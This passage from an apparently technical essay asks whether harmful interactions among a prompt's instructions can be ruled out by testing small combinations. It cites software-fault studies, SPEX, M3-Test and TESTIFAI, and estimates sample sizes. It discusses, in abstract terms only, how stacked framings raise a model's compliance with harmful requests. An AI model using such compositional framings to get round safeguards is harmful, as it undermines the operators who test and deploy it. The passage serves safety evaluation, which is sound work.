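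Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, calls a group of parts a minimal unsafe set if it is unsafe but taking away any one part makes it safe. The three parts above form such a set. Spera proves that two safe sets can become unsafe when joined, using a rule in which two capabilities together produce a forbidden one. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) writes that rule as $p_1 \wedge p_2 \Rightarrow q$, where $\wedge$ means "and". Adding a third condition gives the three-part case,

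$$p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge p_3 \Rightarrow q,$$

and the logic sets no limit on the number of conditions.

The fast algorithm in Spera's paper can check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set by running once on the full set and once with each part left out. Spera therefore appears to be mistaken in classifying this check as coNP-complete, which would probably make it impractical for large sets. Finding every minimal unsafe set is difficult because the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

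The 651 skills that passed inspection can form about 46 million groups of three, over 200 times the number of pairs. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) notes that in a collection of $n$ skills, the number of possible chains of $k$ skills can grow as $n^k$, so the overall risk can rise even if each chain rarely causes harm.

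## Whether a low interaction order can be inferred

If harmful interactions never involved more than two or three instructions, an operator with twenty optional instructions could test combinations up to that size and skip the larger ones. Software testers have records of past faults to support a similar assumption, but there is much less evidence for instructions.

### The evidence from software faults

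Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for managing scientific data. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger it. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They compared these counts with earlier ones for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Most failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

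NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency, also includes a study of network security software. The table shows the share of failures that required at most the given number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
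| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even within software, the value of testing pairs varies a lot. Testing pairs would have caught 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of those in network security software.

These counts also cover only failures that someone noticed and described. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and complicated failures may be the hardest to describe. Complicated failures are also the least likely to be encountered. If every setting is on or off at random, a fault that needs six particular settings appears in one configuration in 64, and a fault that needs ten appears in one in 1,024. The highest counts, however, may be too high, because some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions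 mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones.

Kuhn and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must combine to trigger a system's faults, and suggest relying on a long failure history from similar systems. They also warn that the approach may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. That is a concern for prompts, since Dai and Patel changed compliance just by rearranging the same examples.

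NIST suggests that the counts may be low because programs contain few complicated branches. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% tested one variable and 98% tested at most three, although one tested 19. A language model has no written branching conditions, and any token in a prompt can influence the ones that follow. Interactions between instructions might still be of low order, but NIST's explanation gives no reason to expect that.

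### What the same claim about instructions would need

Counting the conditions that together trigger a software fault is fairly simple because the fault either appears or doesn't. A language model fails at some rate, so the count depends on choices that the tester has to state.

Suppose again that a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time and that each of four framings multiplies the odds of compliance by 4.26.

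| Framings present | Compliance | Interaction of that order, in points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 8% | – | – |
| 2 | 27% | +13 | 0 |
| 3 | 61% | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 87% | −26 | 0 |

There is no interaction in log-odds, but in percentage points there is a four-way interaction of −26, twice the size of any two-way interaction. A tester who worked in percentage points and found only 2 points of three-way interaction might reasonably have stopped before testing for a four-way interaction.

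The threshold for failure matters just as much. For the same model, two framings are enough to cause a failure if the operator calls a prompt unsafe once compliance passes 20%. It takes three with a threshold of 50% and four with a threshold of 80%.

To claim that interactions stop at order $t$, a tester also has to test groups of $t+1$ instructions and collect enough responses that they would probably detect any interaction large enough to matter. Finding no interaction in a small experiment is weak evidence that none exists. Even a large experiment doesn't rule out interactions at higher orders, because harm that depends on the combined total of the instructions' effects can require any number of instructions.

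Finally, the limit would have to hold across models. Anand and Chattaraj's results suggest that the pairs of instructions that conflict vary a good deal between models. The highest order at which instructions conflict might vary less, but nobody has shown this.

### The case for a low order

Simple rules often predict a model's behavior well. Harada and colleagues predicted the joint pass rate to within about 10 points using a regression on the number of instructions. Vasileva found that failures were nearly uncorrelated for a given number of instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, an additive regression explained roughly half of what a perfect rule could. If large high-order interactions were common, these rules should do worse.

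Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, looked for interactions of any size directly. Their method hides random parts of an input, such as words or sentences, and records how the model's output changes. Let $m$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts are hidden, and $f(m)$ the resulting score. Any such function can be written exactly as

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{m \cdot k}\,F(k),$$

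where each $k$ picks out a group of parts and $F(k)$ is the strength of that group's contribution. An input with $n$ parts has $2^n$ groups. SPEX assumes that only a few have a large $F(k)$ and that these groups are small, and then searches for them with a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal.

The assumption worked reasonably well on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. When parts of the input were hidden at random, SPEX predicted the output up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part a separate effect. Most of the important groups had fewer than five parts. For example, in the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identified "never" and "fails" as a pair, while a method without interactions would score each word separately.

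This is evidence against pure additivity as well as for a low interaction order. Some interacting groups were also larger than pairs. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time to an altered version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. Kang and colleagues traced this partly to an interaction among two uses of "trolley" plus the words "pulling" and "lever". They suspect the model had learned the original puzzle too closely.

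However, SPEX can't establish an upper limit on order, because its settings limit order to about five. It also looks for strong contributions, and a rare combination makes only weak ones. Suppose a reply is harmful only when six particular instructions are all present. If harm is scored as 1 and no harm as 0, this rule is spread over 64 groups, each with an $F(k)$ of magnitude 1/64. A method that keeps only the few largest values could discard all 64 and still predict the output well for most prompts.

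SPEX also used a different scale. It measured the model's score for a positive review, or how likely the model was to produce its original answer, and it explained one input at a time. Researchers could apply it to a system prompt by treating each instruction as one part and measuring the log-odds of refusal. That would be worth doing, but it would take many model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor designed to need fewer runs, puts the number for SPEX in the tens of thousands. With the settings in the original SPEX paper, twenty instructions would take about 17,000 runs.

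### Rare combinations and small effects

A rule can be accurate on average while missing a combination that always fails. Suppose three of the twenty instructions always cause a failure when they appear together. A random prompt with five of the twenty contains all three with probability

$$\frac{5 \times 4 \times 3}{20 \times 19 \times 18} = 0.9\%.$$

The fault would therefore lower the average success rate by less than one point, which is well within the error of Harada and colleagues' regression. But an operator doesn't use random prompts, and if the deployed prompt contains those three instructions, the fault affects every conversation.

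The load effect causes the opposite problem, in which each interaction is tiny but there are a great many of them. Vasileva's curve puts the average pass rate at 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1) for $k$ instructions. On a logarithmic scale, each added instruction has the same separate effect and nothing interacts. In percentage points, every group of added instructions interacts, because the alternating sum for $d$ added instructions is

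$$72\% \times (0.922 - 1)^d = 72\% \times (-0.078)^d.$$

The next table uses these terms to predict the pass rate of one instruction in a prompt with 19 others.

| Effects included | Number of terms | Size of each, in points | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% |
| Separate effects | 19 | −5.6 | −35% |
| Pairs as well | 171 | +0.44 | 40% |
| Triples as well | 969 | −0.034 | 7% |
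| Groups of four as well | 3,876 | +0.0027 | 17% |
| All groups (the curve itself) | – | – | 15% |

A three-way interaction of 0.034 points is too small for any realistic experiment to detect, but the 969 triples together lower the prediction by 33 points. A tester who measured every instruction and every pair perfectly, detected no three-way interaction, and added the effects in percentage points would predict 40% when the curve gives 15%.

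Vasileva tested at most 12 instructions, so the figure for 20 is an extrapolation. In this case, the remedy is simply to add the separate effects on the logarithmic scale, which gives exactly 15%. But a tester has to choose the right scale before extrapolating, and results from small prompts alone may not be enough to identify it.

### Joint changes to images and text

Two 2026 studies outside instruction following compared predictions from small tests with the results of larger ones. Their findings appear to disagree, but one study measured individual questions and the other measured averages.

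In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about images. They changed the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had one clean version, 40 with a single change and 400 with a change to both image and text.

They then selected the questions that a model answered acceptably in the clean version and all 40 single-change versions. The table shows how the model did on those questions when both the image and the text changed.

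| Model | Questions that passed every single-change test | Joint tests failed | Questions with at least one joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.0% | 61% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 550 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 540 | 0.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 658 | 0.4% | 26% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, single tests predicted the result of any one joint test very well, but they poorly predicted whether a question was safe under all of them. A failure rate of 0.5% over 400 tests averages about two failures per question, but the failures were concentrated in 29% of the questions, which failed about seven tests each.

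Random variation explains little of this. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. They also reviewed 71 of the most doubtful failures and confirmed 57.

The joint failures could still occur without any interaction between the underlying effects, though. Blur and a typing error might each make the right answer a little less likely, with another answer coming out ahead only when both are present. Their effects on the model's internal scores could then be purely additive, as in the earlier example of parts that add up to a harmful total. Either way, passing the single tests doesn't show that the model can handle both changes together.

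Their test of a standard software-testing method is more informative about order. Each joint test had four settings: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. A set of 25 tests can include every pair of values from different settings. If two values together were enough to cause a failure, any such set would find it. On average, these sets found 53% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL. So for at least 47% and 43% of the affected questions, respectively, the failures depended on three or four of the settings.

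If "blur at strength two" counts as a single factor, all of these failures are two-way interactions. A claim about interaction order therefore has to state what counts as one factor. Instructions are ambiguous in the same way, since "use exactly five bullets" could be one factor or two, a format and a number. Treating it as one on-off instruction does not show what would happen with six bullets.

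Testing the strongest changes first worked better than covering pairs, and found 65% and 68% of the affected questions with the same number of tests. But passing all 25 of the strongest combinations still left 14% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions and 11% of Qwen3-VL's with a failure on another combination. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures on other images worked best. It found 80 to 81% of the affected questions for both models, and records from other models worked almost as well as the model's own. This method may help operators who keep records of old failures, although it may work less well for instructions if conflicts differ as much between models as Anand and Chattaraj's results suggest.

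In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about averages. They tested five small models, four that handle images and one that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Three kinds of change at six levels each, including none, give 216 combinations. One has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. The researchers trained a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the 91 combinations with at most two changes, then used it to predict results for the 125 with three.

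If changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each change alone would be enough to predict accuracy under the combination. The random forest can also learn from pairs that depart from this rule. Its predictions of average accuracy over large groups of combinations were mostly within 7 points. The largest error was 11 points, in a region where all three changes were at least moderately severe. Results for one and two changes also predicted combinations of four, with 171 tests used to predict the other 1,125.

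Two things weaken this evidence slightly. Arif and colleagues chose the random forest's settings by checking its predictions against real results for three changes, so the method used some information from the order it was supposed to predict. They also report that more than 90% of all 216 predictions were within 10 points, but 91 of those combinations were in the training data. As many as one in six of the triples outside the training data could have been off by more than 10 points.

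A random forest also can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training data. If three severe changes together reduce accuracy more than any pair does, the forest will overestimate accuracy, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order effects can make the method's predictions wrong, and they found that adding a modest number of three-change tests improved them.

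Neither study's results apply directly to instructions. Both studies used changes that were meant to leave the right answer the same, whereas an instruction changes what a good answer is. Noise also mostly makes a model worse, while an instruction can make refusal more likely in one prompt and less likely in another, so its effect is harder to predict from smaller tests. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters in M3-Test.

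The difference between an average and a single case probably does apply to combined instructions. An operator who deploys one fixed prompt is much like someone relying on one of Wan and Wang's questions. Good predictions for the average combination don't show that the combination in the operator's prompt is safe.

### What a direct test would cost

None of the experiments on instructions described so far estimated a three-way interaction between them. Part of the reason is the number of groups. Twenty on-off instructions contain

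$$\binom{20}{2} = 190 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140 \text{ triples}, \qquad \binom{20}{4} = 4{,}845 \text{ groups of four}.$$

The other part is the number of responses. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests about 10% of the time, and the tester wants to detect a two-way interaction of 5 points. There are four cells (combinations of on and off), with $n$ independent responses in each. The variance of an estimated rate is $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances of the four rates add, so the standard error of the interaction is

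$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}.$$

A result is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that point, the true interaction must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 4 \times 0.09}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}130.$$

A three-way interaction combines eight rates instead of four. This doubles the variance, so each cell needs about 2,260 responses. Each additional order of interaction doubles both the number of cells and the responses needed per cell, which quadruples the total.

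| Order | Groups among 20 instructions | Cells per group | Responses per cell | Responses per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 4 | 1,130 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 8 | 2,260 | 18,100 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 16 | 4,520 | 72,300 |

By the same formula, an experiment with 20 responses per cell has an 80% chance of detecting a two-way interaction only if the interaction is at least 38 points. Using the same few requests repeatedly would raise that minimum, because the responses would not be independent.

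Testing all 1,140 triples separately would take about 21 million responses. A factorial design needs only 18,100. It switches each of the twenty instructions on or off at random for every response, so one eighth of the responses fall into each cell of every triple, and the same responses can be used to test all the triples. At the 5% level, 1,140 tests would produce about 57 false alarms even if there were no interactions. Dividing the 5% by 1,140 to prevent this raises the requirement to about 56,000 responses for each model, which a developer or a large operator could afford.

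This design estimates each three-way interaction as an average over the presence and absence of the other 17 instructions. If an interaction appears only when a fourth instruction is present, the estimate is half the interaction's size in that condition. If the interaction changes sign depending on the fourth instruction, the estimate could be zero.

Software testers manage with far fewer tests because a deterministic program needs only one run per configuration. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give a formula for the fewest tests that include every on-off combination of every pair. For $k$ settings, it is the smallest $N$ for which

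$$k \le \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}.$$

With $N = 7$ the right side is 15, and with $N = 8$ it is 35, so eight prompts are enough to cover all pairs of twenty instructions. If some instructions contradict each other and can't appear together, finding the smallest set of prompts becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case.

Testing eight prompts can show that something is wrong, but not which instructions are responsible. Describing the separate effects and pairwise interactions of twenty instructions takes 211 numbers, or 1,351 with three-way interactions included, and eight prompts supply only eight rates.

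Severe interactions are much easier to find than small ones. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 2% of the time under most triples of instructions but 40% of the time under one triple. Six responses to that triple have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.6⁶). Testing every triple this way takes 6,840 responses. About 130 of the other triples would also produce a harmful reply by chance, and the tester would have to retest those. An operator could therefore search for severe three-way failures without the far larger experiment needed to show that small ones are absent.
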